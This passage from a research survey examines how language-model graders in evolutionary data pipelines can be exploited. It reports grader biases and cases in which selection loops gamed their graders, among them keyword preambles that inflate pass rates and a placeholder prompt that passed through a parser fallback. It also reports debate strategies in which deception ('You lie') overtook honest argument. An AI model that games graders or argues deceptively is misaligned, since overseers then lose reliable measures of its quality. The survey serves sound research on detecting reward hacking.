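
Rewarding surface features is the most dangerous grader error for an evolutionary pipeline, because a generator can add the same feature to a sample on almost any topic. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured several such biases by giving graders a correct answer and an incorrect one that had been made more attractive. In the authority test, for instance, the incorrect answer cited invented studies and institutions, while the correct one cited nothing. The table shows how often three graders, given an ordinary prompt, still chose the correct answer across the 500 pairs in each test.

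| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 79% | 71% | 51% |
| Confident wording | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Professional formatting | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Greater length | 94% | 95% | 76% |
| Positive tone | 86% | 86% | 79% |
| Claim that most people prefer it | 95% | 88% | 90% |

Some of these errors would have happened without the decoration. The tests for citations and confident wording can be compared fairly because both use questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Gemma 4 was right 93% of the time against confident wording but only 51% of the time, no better than guessing, against invented citations. The middle column shows the model that LLM-jp used to grade its own reasoning data. A generator can invent a citation in a few words, so a pipeline with one of these graders could easily fill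 a dataset with invented citations.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two responses with the grader's verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 graders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares responses with expanded versions of themselves. Three graders favored the longer version, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). These results are compatible because ordinary responses differ in so many other ways that length may explain almost nothing about the verdict. Padding an answer while keeping its content can still raise its score, and a generator that rewrites text repeatedly has many chances to add padding.

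Reward models have similar biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For each school math problem, they prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. The developers had overcorrected, so a filter built on these newer models would discard some correct answers for being wordy.

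All five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. Selecting training data with any of them would teach the trained model to sound certain even when it is wrong.

Reward models can also favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added an incorrect suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Evolved instructions often contain made-up premises, some of which will be false, and a grader with this bias would tend to approve answers that accept the false ones.

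Pipelines that compare two samples also face position bias. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose the same position about 69% of the time. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal the bias, because Qwen's verdicts were highly consistent from run to run.

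### Missed faults

If the grader cannot detect a fault, selection neither removes it nor directly makes it more common. The filtered data then contains such faults at the rate the generator produces them, plus any that accompany features the grader scores highly.

How well a grader detects faults depends heavily on the information it is given. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 verified records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a hospital database, such as looking up a lab result and ordering medication, and planted 416 single faults in copies of them. The faults included wrong patients, tenfold dose errors and skipped lab checks. Six open-weight graders judged the originals and the faulty copies separately. The main measure was how much more often a grader flagged a faulty copy than its original.

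When the graders saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records, and they flagged faulty copies with an unchanged answer no more often. A test using only faulty records would have made them appear to catch more than half the faults. When the graders also saw the agent's actions, they flagged these faulty copies 46 percentage points more often than correct records, but they still flagged 39% of the correct records. When they saw the database's responses as well, the difference was 81 points and false alarms fell to 7%.

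Misreported values, such as a lab result that differs from the one in the database, remained the hardest to detect. Showing the graders the agent's reasoning lowered the detection measure for these errors by 18 points. The reasoning could contain the false value, which may have made the final report look consistent. Many data pipelines also have the generator write out its reasoning for the grader.

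A more capable grader may not make up for missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three graders, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on claims that were supposed to follow from a source text. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The worst grader with access to the source scored 0.775, higher than the 0.587 scored by the best grader without it.

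One example is a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answer was that the passages provided did not allow an estimate, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A grader given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, since admitting ignorance usually looks like good practice. It flagged the answer when given the passages as well. A filter that checks instructions and answers without the underlying documents would accept many such samples, whatever model it used.

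Long chains of reasoning are hard to grade even when the text contains everything needed to check them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two experts' grades agreed at 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the proof, and none reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best public models can now produce proofs far beyond this level, but the study tested grading with partial credit, which requires a model to find a subtle gap and decide how much it matters.

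### Misjudged severity

A grader may detect a flaw and still deduct too little or too much. In the olympiad experiment, with the reference solution available, Gemini 3 Pro scored proofs too high by an average of 1.35 points out of 7. Kimi K2.5 scored them too high by 2.24 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them too low by 0.69.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model graders' marks with experts' marks on 224 student answers from high-school math exams and 224 answers written by language models. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more points on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the models' answers. The error rate on models' answers is more relevant for synthetic data, and for GPT-5.2 it was still 26.9%. When a second person marked 50 of the student answers, no mark differed from the first by two points.

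Mao and colleagues examined 64 student answers that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged by at least two points. Of these, 26 were errors of severity, often because the grader gave partial credit for reasoning the answer did not contain. Another 20 involved logical gaps that human markers penalized more heavily, and the other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. A filter with this weakness would keep solutions that look roughly right. These are especially harmful training examples because the trained model copies their gaps.

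Graders can also score too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares several graders with human labels on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. Depending on the grader, 88% to 99.5% of errors were scores below the human label. Three of the graders matched the label exactly on 39% to 45% of essays for cohesion, but on less than 4% for grammar.

A constant error of this kind would be harmless in best-of-n, since subtracting one point from every candidate leaves the winner unchanged. With a fixed pass mark, it changes how many samples pass, and a mark that works for essays could be far too low for proofs. An error that depends on the type of flaw is worse because it also changes which candidate wins. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compares people's and models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. People rated descriptions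 with a wrong color 20 points lower than descriptions with a wrong age, while GPT-4o rated the two about equally. A pipeline that used GPT-4o to choose between two such descriptions would often keep the one people considered worse.

Training a grader on a subject does not necessarily make it better at judging severity. In Ghafouri's experiment, MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, was the only one of the six graders to miss potentially dangerous medication overdoses. It also did worse overall than the general model of the same size.

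### Prompt wording and score scale

The same model can be a good or a poor filter depending on its instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares six models on human-graded proofs and finds that the accuracy of all six depends on the prompt. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ospanov and colleagues tried three published grading prompts on their proofs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 depending on the prompt.

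The material supplied with the prompt can change whether a grader scores too high or too low. In a test with its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3.5-27B scored proofs 1.54 points too high when it had a reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.40 points too low when it had neither. Removing both would turn a lenient filter into one that rejects nearly everything.

The choice of scale seems to matter less, although the evidence is more limited. Doddapaneni and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they changed their rubric's scale from 1–3 to 1–5. Fein and colleagues used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" for confidence instead of a 0–10 scale because some reward models were biased toward particular numbers.

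A grader's accuracy on one kind of data is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences in conversations, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that chose Llama to filter math data because of its MT-Bench rank would have picked one of the worst of the 21.

### What deliberate search adds

Deliberate search uses the grader's outputs to find samples that it overrates. A test with planted flaws covers only the flaws that someone thought of, and a random sample covers only what the generator commonly produces.

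Suppose a grader greatly overrates samples that combine three features, each of which independently appears in 1% of ordinary samples. All three occur together in one sample in a million. If each feature raises the score a little by itself, a search can try about 100 variants to find one feature, keep it, and look for the next, so it needs about 300 attempts on average to find all three. If the features raise the score only in combination, the search can't find them one at a time this way, because samples with only one or two of them score no higher. A pipeline that breeds from its highest scorers follows the same procedure, even if nobody intended it as an attack.

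Research on such attacks is recent. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45, all published since 2020. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one of the broader assessments, tested 15 methods of manipulating graders, using 13 models and eight types of task. It started with deliberately poor answers, so a high score was clearly a mistake, and subtracted any real change in quality from the change in score.

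On machine translation, the most effective method raised the score in about 95% of cases, averaged over four graders. When the grader had to choose between the manipulated answer and a good reference answer, it failed to choose the reference 51% of the time, about the same as chance. That figure includes mistakes the grader would have made without the manipulation.

Success also varied by task. Averaged over three methods and four graders, it was 74% for summaries of code and 70% for summaries of text, but about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that fluency and completeness are easier to fake than a correct answer. Success in mathematics differed widely between graders, from 7% for one small model to 60% for another. Open-ended instructions, which make up much of the data in evolutionary pipelines, appear to be the most vulnerable.

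The most effective method worked on all four graders without being tuned to any of them. Methods that searched for weaknesses using one model's internal calculations mostly failed on the others. Such a search can therefore produce an exploit that works on only one grader, which is one reason to use a panel. However, a commercial grader on Alibaba Cloud largely resisted the standard manipulations but gave much higher scores to inputs that the researchers had optimized, so testing only the standard manipulations would have made it appear safe.

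Li and colleagues also put one manipulated answer among two to ten candidates and found that it generally won less often as the number of candidates grew. This does not make a large best-of-n pool safe, because they kept the number of manipulated answers at one, and a larger pool would usually contain more exploits.

Search can also produce better tests of graders. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write flawed proofs that should earn a particular grade, then criticize and revise them for up to five rounds. Experts who checked 50 of these proofs gave grades within one point of the intended grade 83% of the time. Proofs with errors planted by people were still slightly harder for the graders, so the search did not find everything that a mathematician would.

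### When generator and grader are related

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to overrate its own outputs. It could arise because the grader can identify its own outputs, because it scores a familiar style higher, or because it makes the same factual errors as the generator, and each cause needs a different test.

Telling a grader that a judgment is its own seems to have little effect on how accurately it reviews that judgment. Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review a judgment, describing it as the model's own in one condition and as an external model's in the other. Accuracy after the review differed between conditions by at most 0.8 percentage points on any of seven biases. This rules out a large effect of the label, but not of a familiar style or a shared belief, which would be present in both conditions.

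Fein and colleagues measured style by how likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation, ignoring its sign, averaged only about 0.1, but it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. In some cases the reward model penalized the style. Selection can turn a modest correlation into a visible shift. If score and style are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will on average be 0.75 standard deviations closer to the favored style, assuming the correlation holds among answers to the same prompt.

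*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that its researchers decided against using small or inexpensive models to check proofs because the ones they tried, including gpt-oss-120b, were either too inaccurate or clearly biased toward certain models' proofs.

A fair measure of self-preference has to separate a lenient grader from a good generator. To separate the two, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions from passages in which the researchers have changed a value. Each model then grades all the answers with the original passages at hand, so the researchers can compare a model's grade for its own mistake with the other two models' grades for the same answer. The design cannot measure shared false beliefs, because the mistakes come from the altered passages and the graders can look up the right value.

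Preference leakage extends the problem to the trained model. A model trained on a generator's data picks up some of the generator's style and beliefs, so a grader related to the generator may overrate that model too. If a team uses one model family to write the data, filter it and evaluate the result, a high final score may partly measure how similar the trained model is to the grader.

Errors are hardest for a grader to catch when the model that generated the text is prone to the same ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how a GPT-based grader may give high scores to incorrect clinical text from a GPT model because neither can recognize the error. The grader then does not provide an independent check.

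Grader scores alone cannot reveal errors that the grader shares with the generator. Suppose 20% of a generator's samples contain a false claim. A related grader passes 95% of the good samples and, because it shares most of the generator's errors, 80% of the bad ones. It passes 92% of all samples, and about 17% of those are bad. Now suppose a better generator makes errors in only 4.6% of its samples, and an unrelated grader passes 95% of the good samples and 30% of the bad ones. The pass rate is again 92%, but only 1.5% of the accepted samples are bad, less than a tenth of the first dataset's error rate. Rescoring the samples with the first grader would not help, because it would repeat its mistakes. Distinguishing the two datasets requires outside information, such as an expert's check or a reliable source.

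A grader from another company may still make the same errors as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If each model picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. Replacing a weak grader with a strong one should reduce the number of missed errors, but those that remain are more likely to be errors that a strong generator also makes.

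## Do selection loops exploit their graders in practice?

A grader's blind spot harms a dataset only if selection favors examples that exploit it, and the evidence on how often that happens is mixed. Some loops have clearly exploited their graders, while others have used a grader to improve real quality. Most of the loops in both groups evolved something other than training data, such as images, prompts or debating strategies.

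### Precedents from evolutionary computation

Evolution exploited learned graders long before language models became graders. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to maximize an image classifier's confidence that they showed a particular object. Against a classifier for handwritten digits, each run produced images that looked nothing like digits and reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool, but images evolved with a second encoding still reached a median confidence of 88% over 1,000 categories, similar to the figure for real photographs. That encoding can also produce recognizable pictures, which users of the website Picbreeder had bred by choosing the images they liked. After the researchers retrained the photograph classifier to recognize fooling images,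 its median confidence in newly evolved ones fell to 12%, but the digit classifier was still easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining. An average of three different classifiers still gave at least 90% confidence to fooling images in 231 categories.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs and simulated organisms subverted their intentions or exposed unnoticed bugs in their code. The researchers told these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens. It does suggest that exploits are a general risk of evolutionary search rather than of one particular kind of grader.

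### A loop whose claims could be checked

The most carefully controlled test with language-model graders concerns scientific hypotheses. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models propose claims whose truth a program could look up. They pre-registered the study, writing down their predictions and pass criteria before running each stage.

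The claims concern two published tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small neural networks on three image datasets. The networks differ only in the operation on each of six connections. HPOBench covers 30,000 settings of another kind of network on three tasks. Each claim states that a change has a larger, or smaller, effect on accuracy when some condition holds. For example, one claim is that putting a certain operation on one connection helps less if another connection is missing. On NAS-Bench-201, a claim counts as true if the difference has the stated direction and is at least 2 percentage points on all three datasets. The example narrowly fails because the difference is 2.73 and 2.57 points on two datasets but only 1.93 on the third. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 are true, so random guesses would be right 11% of the time.

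Yang and Shi evolved the harness, the set of prompts and steps around the model that writes the hypotheses, rather than the hypotheses themselves, much as Auto Evol-Instruct evolves a rewriting prompt. A harness can assign roles to the generator, have it draft extra claims and choose among them, and include a strategy of up to 150 words. In each of three rounds, Claude Opus, acting as the optimizer, read the scored results so far and proposed three edited harnesses, and the program tried each in six runs. A grader, also Claude Opus, scored the hypotheses for novelty and for quality, each from 1 to 10.

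The search considered nine candidates in total. The researchers evolved the harness with Claude Sonnet as the generator on NAS-Bench-201, then used it unchanged with two other generators and on HPOBench. They compared the harness with a direct request for ten hypotheses, using 24 new runs per condition.

| Benchmark | Generator | True claims, direct request | True claims, evolved harness | Grader score, direct request | Grader score, evolved harness |
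|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet | 79% | 43% | not scored | not scored |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench | Claude Opus | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench | GPT | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The grader's score rose in every comparison that had one, while precision, the share of claims that were true, fell by between 46% and 68% of its original value. The models were recent (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), so an outdated grader does not explain the result.

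The text of the evolved harness explains much of the damage. Its strategy bans two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". The first kind is that the effect of a change depends on what it replaces, for example that an upgrade helps more when the old setting was weak. The second kind concerns conditions that leave the changed component unused. But experts often find claims obvious because they are true. On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5% of all possible claims of the first kind are true, compared with 6.7% of those that involve neither the replaced setting nor a missing connection. With the evolved harness, the first kind fell from 68% of Sonnet's claims to 3%.

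The ban does not explain the whole loss. On HPOBench, Yang and Shi could compare claims of a type that both harnesses produced. Depending on the generator, 80% to 96% of these claims were true after a direct request, but only 35% to 43% were true with the evolved harness. The strategy also included instructions to look for indirect mechanisms and to explain why the opposite claim was plausible too, which may have led the generator toward claims that were about as likely to be false as true.

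Before optimization, the grader's quality rating correlated with the number of true claims (0.53 across 72 earlier runs with various harnesses), which a team could have taken as good evidence for using it. However, its novelty rating tended to be higher when other models rated the claims as less plausible (a correlation of −0.58), and optimization raised the novelty rating in a way that made the claims less accurate. This resembles the causal kind of Goodhart failure described earlier.

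To test whether persuasive explanations had misled the grader, Yang and Shi removed the one-sentence explanation that came with each hypothesis and had the grader score all the runs again. The grader still gave the evolved harness a significantly higher score in four of the six pairs, always because of novelty. Most of the exploit was evidently in the hypotheses themselves, so removing the explanations would not have fixed it.

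A second grader, GPT-6 Astra, disagreed. In all six comparisons it rated the evolved harness's claims higher for novelty, by 0.83 to 1.08 points, but lower for quality, by 0.54 to 1.00. The total of the two scores rose by at most 0.33, so a team that looked only at the total would have missed the drop in quality.

Yang and Shi warn that all of these results concern one harness from one optimizer run. The six rows of the table show that the harness does damage with different generators and on different data. Because the rows are not independent cases of a loop finding an exploit, they provide little evidence of how often a new run would find one.

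### The same optimizer with a score tied to truth

The study also produced a harness that improved the results. In this case, the optimizer's score depended on the tables and counted claims that were true and that a panel of other models had considered less than 50% likely.

The resulting harness has Sonnet draft 30 claims and then, in a separate call, choose ten. The instruction is to keep claims that Sonnet itself considers at least 55% likely but expects other models to put below 50%. To measure the effect, Yang and Shi defined the excess truth of a run as

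R = Σ (T − π),

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's probability for the claim after a correction for the panel's typical errors. A true claim that the panel considers 30% likely adds 0.7, while a false claim that it considers 97% likely subtracts 0.97.

On NAS-Bench-201, excess truth rose from 1.10 per run with a direct request to 2.87 with the new harness, and precision rose from 79% to 83%. Ten claims picked at random from the same drafts would have scored only 1.32, so most of the gain came from how the claims were chosen rather than from the larger pool. A variant that kept the ten claims Sonnet rated most likely did no better than a direct request.

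Both harnesses draft extra claims and have a language model choose among them, so that step alone did not ruin precision. In the useful harness, Sonnet chooses once from a pool. The search that designed this harness was scored against the tables, whereas the search for the harmful one was scored by a language model.

The positive result is fragile. The researchers chose this harness after rescoring 19 evaluations, although they then confirmed the result in new runs. They tested it with only one generator on one benchmark. Without the ten most influential claims, the gain over the original direct requests almost disappears. It is also unclear why the selection works. When the researchers asked Sonnet separately for probabilities, only 27% of the chosen claims reached 55%, compared with 45% of the rejected ones.

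A score based on whether claims are true can also be flawed. The researchers had asked the panel about only one direction, so the optimizer's score gave no credit to true claims that predicted a smaller effect, which made up more than half of the true claims. For Sonnet and GPT on NAS-Bench-201, excess truth rose under the harmful harness even as precision fell sharply, partly because a false claim lowers excess truth only slightly if the panel doubted it too. Yang and Shi therefore count a rise in excess truth as an improvement only if precision stays at 80% or more of its previous level.

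Most data pipelines select samples directly, which can have the same effect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies graders that judge answers without a reference solution, and finds that best-of-16 selection alone on programming problems produces the same pattern as training against the grader. With unit tests as the measure of correctness, graders from the Llama and Mistral families went from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many when a one-word change made their instructions lenient instead of strict.

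### Incidents in prompt optimization

Exploits have also turned up in commercial use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment.

In the compliance tasks, a model decides whether a contract clause breaks a rule, marks the offending words and explains its decision. A grader compares the explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The grader weighted certain standard terms heavily, and the optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at finding defects.

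A trick like this could spread quickly through an evolutionary data pipeline, even if it were rare at first. The preamble fits almost any clause, so it would survive rewriting, and samples with it would pass more than three times as often as samples without it.

The second incident involved a loop meant to improve a grader. A language model rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimizer rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned plain text without the required fields, and the program that read its replies silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The original grader had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was slightly closer to the reference scores. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

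This exploit relied on the error handling around the grader, not the grader's judgment. A data pipeline that counts an unreadable verdict as a pass would have a similar weakness. Selection would favor any sample that made the grader reply in the wrong format, such as a very long sample or one containing its own instructions.

A loop can also do harm by following a grading error that it did not have to search for. In one of Wahi's suites, a bug in importing human feedback had labeled some clauses as compliant even though the reviewer had described a violation. The evaluated model lost points for correctly objecting to a contract that lacked certain tax clauses, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This made the model worse at its task, whereas a single evaluation would only have produced one wrong score.

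These examples are evidence that exploits occur in real systems, but not of how often. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases each, and most had fewer than 20. Each pass rate came from a single run with models from one family. If both rates in the vocabulary result come from one of the compliance suites, which had at most 19 cases, the 23.1% must be 3 of 13 explanations. A rate of 80.0% is impossible with 13, so the two runs apparently scored different numbers of cases. An increase this large is still unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is unreliable.

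Most changes caused no trouble. In about 50 iterations, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of which were ordinary rewrites that had lowered the pass rate. On the largest suite, with 100 contracts, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the prompt was not merely overfitted to the training cases. The result is weaker evidence of real improvement, because a language model graded both sets, and a change that exploited the grader's general weaknesses would have raised both rates.

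### Loops that improved with a grader's help

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, set out to show that evolution can work when a language model provides the only score. Their system, MADE, first splits a request into yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, these might include whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. One model generates four candidate solutions, and a stronger one checks each against every requirement. A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. The best candidate survives unchanged, the top half become parents, and the generator revises them using the grader's written comments. The process runs for three rounds.

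On a software-development benchmark, the share of requirements met rose from 48% for the best initial candidate to 62% after evolution. This measure counts a requirement only if the ones it depends on are also met. On the harder half of InfoBench, a test of instructions with many constraints, the share of answers that satisfied every constraint rose from 72% to 95%. The answers averaged 1,987 characters, down from 2,025, so padding can't explain the gain.

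Other results are weaker evidence. On a test of reasoning and planning, the average rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the scores came from the same grader that guided the evolution. The loop could have produced the same rise by exploiting the grader's blind spots. The same grader also scored a chart-drawing benchmark, where the average rose from 46 to 60 out of 100. There it had a reference chart for comparison, which makes an exploit less likely but still possible. Zhao and colleagues tested the grader by repeating its ratings under added noise, and the ratings hardly changed. This rules out random error as a major problem but not bias, because a biased grader can be just as consistent.

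The share of software tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. These figures are consistent with a drop from two tasks to one out of 55, which is too small to be statistically significant. Nearly all the solutions remained incomplete, even though they met more of the requirements.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) have a better independent measure in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, a study of debates. They evolved short prompts that tell a model how to argue. Two copies of a model read a story and defend different answers to a question about it. A third model, which has not read the story, decides from the debate which answer is right. The researchers started with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they gave the prompts chess-style ratings based on their wins and replaced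 the worse half of each family with variants of the better half. As a control, one family of deliberately bad prompts evolved in the opposite direction.

The rating depended only on which side the grader believed. Even so, strategies with higher ratings led to more correct verdicts on new questions when both sides used the same strategy. The correlation was 0.892 in a run with a 7-billion-parameter model. That figure needs caution because the run used only ten questions and the correlation included the deliberately bad prompts. Very poor strategies can produce a high correlation even if ratings are a poor measure of the differences among good ones.

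Reedi and colleagues also ran the same tournaments with pairs of strategies that earned their rating by leading the grader to the correct answer. In 10 of 12 conditions, the strategies evolved for persuasion lost less accuracy between the training questions and new ones than those evolved for truth. This does not by itself show that persuasion is the better goal, because a loop that never uses the correct answers has less opportunity to overfit to them, and the strategies evolved for truth often had higher accuracy on the training questions.

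In a run with 100 questions, rational arguments led for most of the generations, but deception overtook them in the last two. A slightly shorter run would not have shown this. The deception family had started from prompts such as "You invent data" and "You lie". Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not use persuasion as the only goal, because it can reward deceptive strategies.

### What separated the good loops from the bad ones

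The amount of selection does not explain the difference. The harmful harness came from nine candidates, and MADE's evolution was about as short. The debate strategies went through 20 generations, by far the most selection of the three, yet the higher-rated ones led to more accurate verdicts.

A more likely explanation is how the rewarded feature relates to quality among the candidates the loop can reach. Yang and Shi's grader rewarded novelty, but claims that surprise experts are less often true than claims they expect. In a debate about a story, the side with the correct answer can usually find support in the text, so better arguing tends to help that side more. MADE's requirements are part of the task, so a solution that meets more of them is normally better.

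Each side in the debates also has an opponent that has read the same story and can point out an invented quotation before the grader decides. A grader in a data pipeline normally sees only the sample, with no opponent to challenge it. Each pair of strategies argued both sides of a question in both speaking orders, and a limit of 600 words per debate prevented either side from winning by writing more.

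Narrow questions leave less room for a good impression to influence the verdict. It is hard to convince a grader that a chart has a title when it doesn't, but a vague standard such as novelty can be met in many ways. However, a loop that uses narrow questions can neglect whatever the questions don't cover. Genetic Instruct falls in between because Majumdar and colleagues asked their grader a broad yes-or-no question, whether a solution met the minimum requirements.

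These loops also differ in their tasks, models and measures, so comparing them can only suggest causes. To identify them, an experiment would have to change one feature at a time, for example by adding an opponent to an otherwise identical loop.

How researchers measured success may also explain part of the contrast. If Yang and Shi had reported only the grader's ratings, their harmful harness would have looked like an improvement for every generator tested. Some published successes measured by the grader's own scores could therefore be undetected failures.

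### No direct test on evolved instructions

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that directly measures whether selection loops exploit their graders when evolving instruction data, though several studies come close. Such an experiment would evolve instructions under a language-model grader, have people label a random sample of the survivors from every generation, and compare them with survivors of a loop that selects at random.

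*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) compares a grader's scores with human ratings over several rounds of essay editing. One model edits the essay, and another scores it and gives feedback. The grader and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The grader then rated the edited versions much higher than people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the grader's stayed high. This was more likely when the two models had seen the same parts of the earlier exchange, and in one setting both scores kept rising. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the loop revised a text in response to feedback without choosing among competing candidates. The results provide little evidence about how quickly the scores would diverge in a large population.

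*SEIF* (2026) evolves instructions and checks its graders against human labels over three rounds. Its filter removes instructions with contradictory constraints. To test it, people edited a set of instructions so that half contained a contradiction, and the filter continued to find these in every round. This is reassuring about the filter's general ability, but because people planted the contradictions, the test can't show whether the instructions that survive selection contain kinds the filter misses.

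In *DataEvolver* (2026), two people rated 50 finished samples from each of four groups of tasks, and their ratings agreed closely with the grader's. This check is more relevant than one on ordinary text because the samples come from a loop guided by that grader. However, the paper reports agreement for each group of tasks as a whole, which does not show whether agreement weakened from one generation to the next.

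Other projects use a second model in place of people. *Code2Math* (2026) evolves math problems, and an outside grader confirmed most of the problems that its own verifier had accepted. In *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 compared evolved benchmark tasks with their seeds after every round. Task quality did not change steadily. One measure, the robustness of each task's automatic evaluation, collapsed in the eighth round for programming tasks and in the fourth for competition math, and later recovered to more than 90%. A comparison of only the first and last rounds would have missed both collapses. By the end, 70% of tasks met all three of the model's criteria, though a second model may miss the same flaws as the first.

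*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), in which a model writes questions, answers them and judges the results, reports that without the grader's quality filter, poor questions entered the dataset and spread during training. This is evidence that filtering helps, but it does not settle whether selection loops exploit their graders, because a filter can stop many bad samples and still favor those that exploit it.

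The missing experiment need not be very expensive. It would take about 300 labels per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of good samples, at the usual 5% significance level. Six generations and an equally large control group would take about 3,600 labels. With only 50 labels per generation, researchers could reliably detect only falls of about 25 points or more, so a small audit might easily miss an exploit that was still spreading.

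## Does selection narrow the data?

A repetitive dataset can have four causes, and only the last two involve selection. The generator may keep writing the same few things. Mutation may push every instruction in the same direction, for example by always adding a constraint. The grader may give higher scores to one style or topic. Finally, most samples may descend from a few seeds because the other lineages died out. Replacing the grader will not fix a repetitive generator, so a team has to know which cause it is dealing with.

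### Measures of diversity

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes many ways to measure diversity, most of which compare words, embeddings or attributes. Evolutionary pipelines can also measure it by counting lineages.

- **N-gram overlap** is the share of short word sequences that two samples have in common, averaged over many pairs. It is cheap and works on any text, but it misses samples that ask for the same thing in different words.
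- **Embedding spread** is the average distance between samples after a model has turned each one into a vector, with similar meanings close together. It needs no knowledge of the subject, but it can miss differences that matter in a specialized field, such as which algorithm solves a problem.
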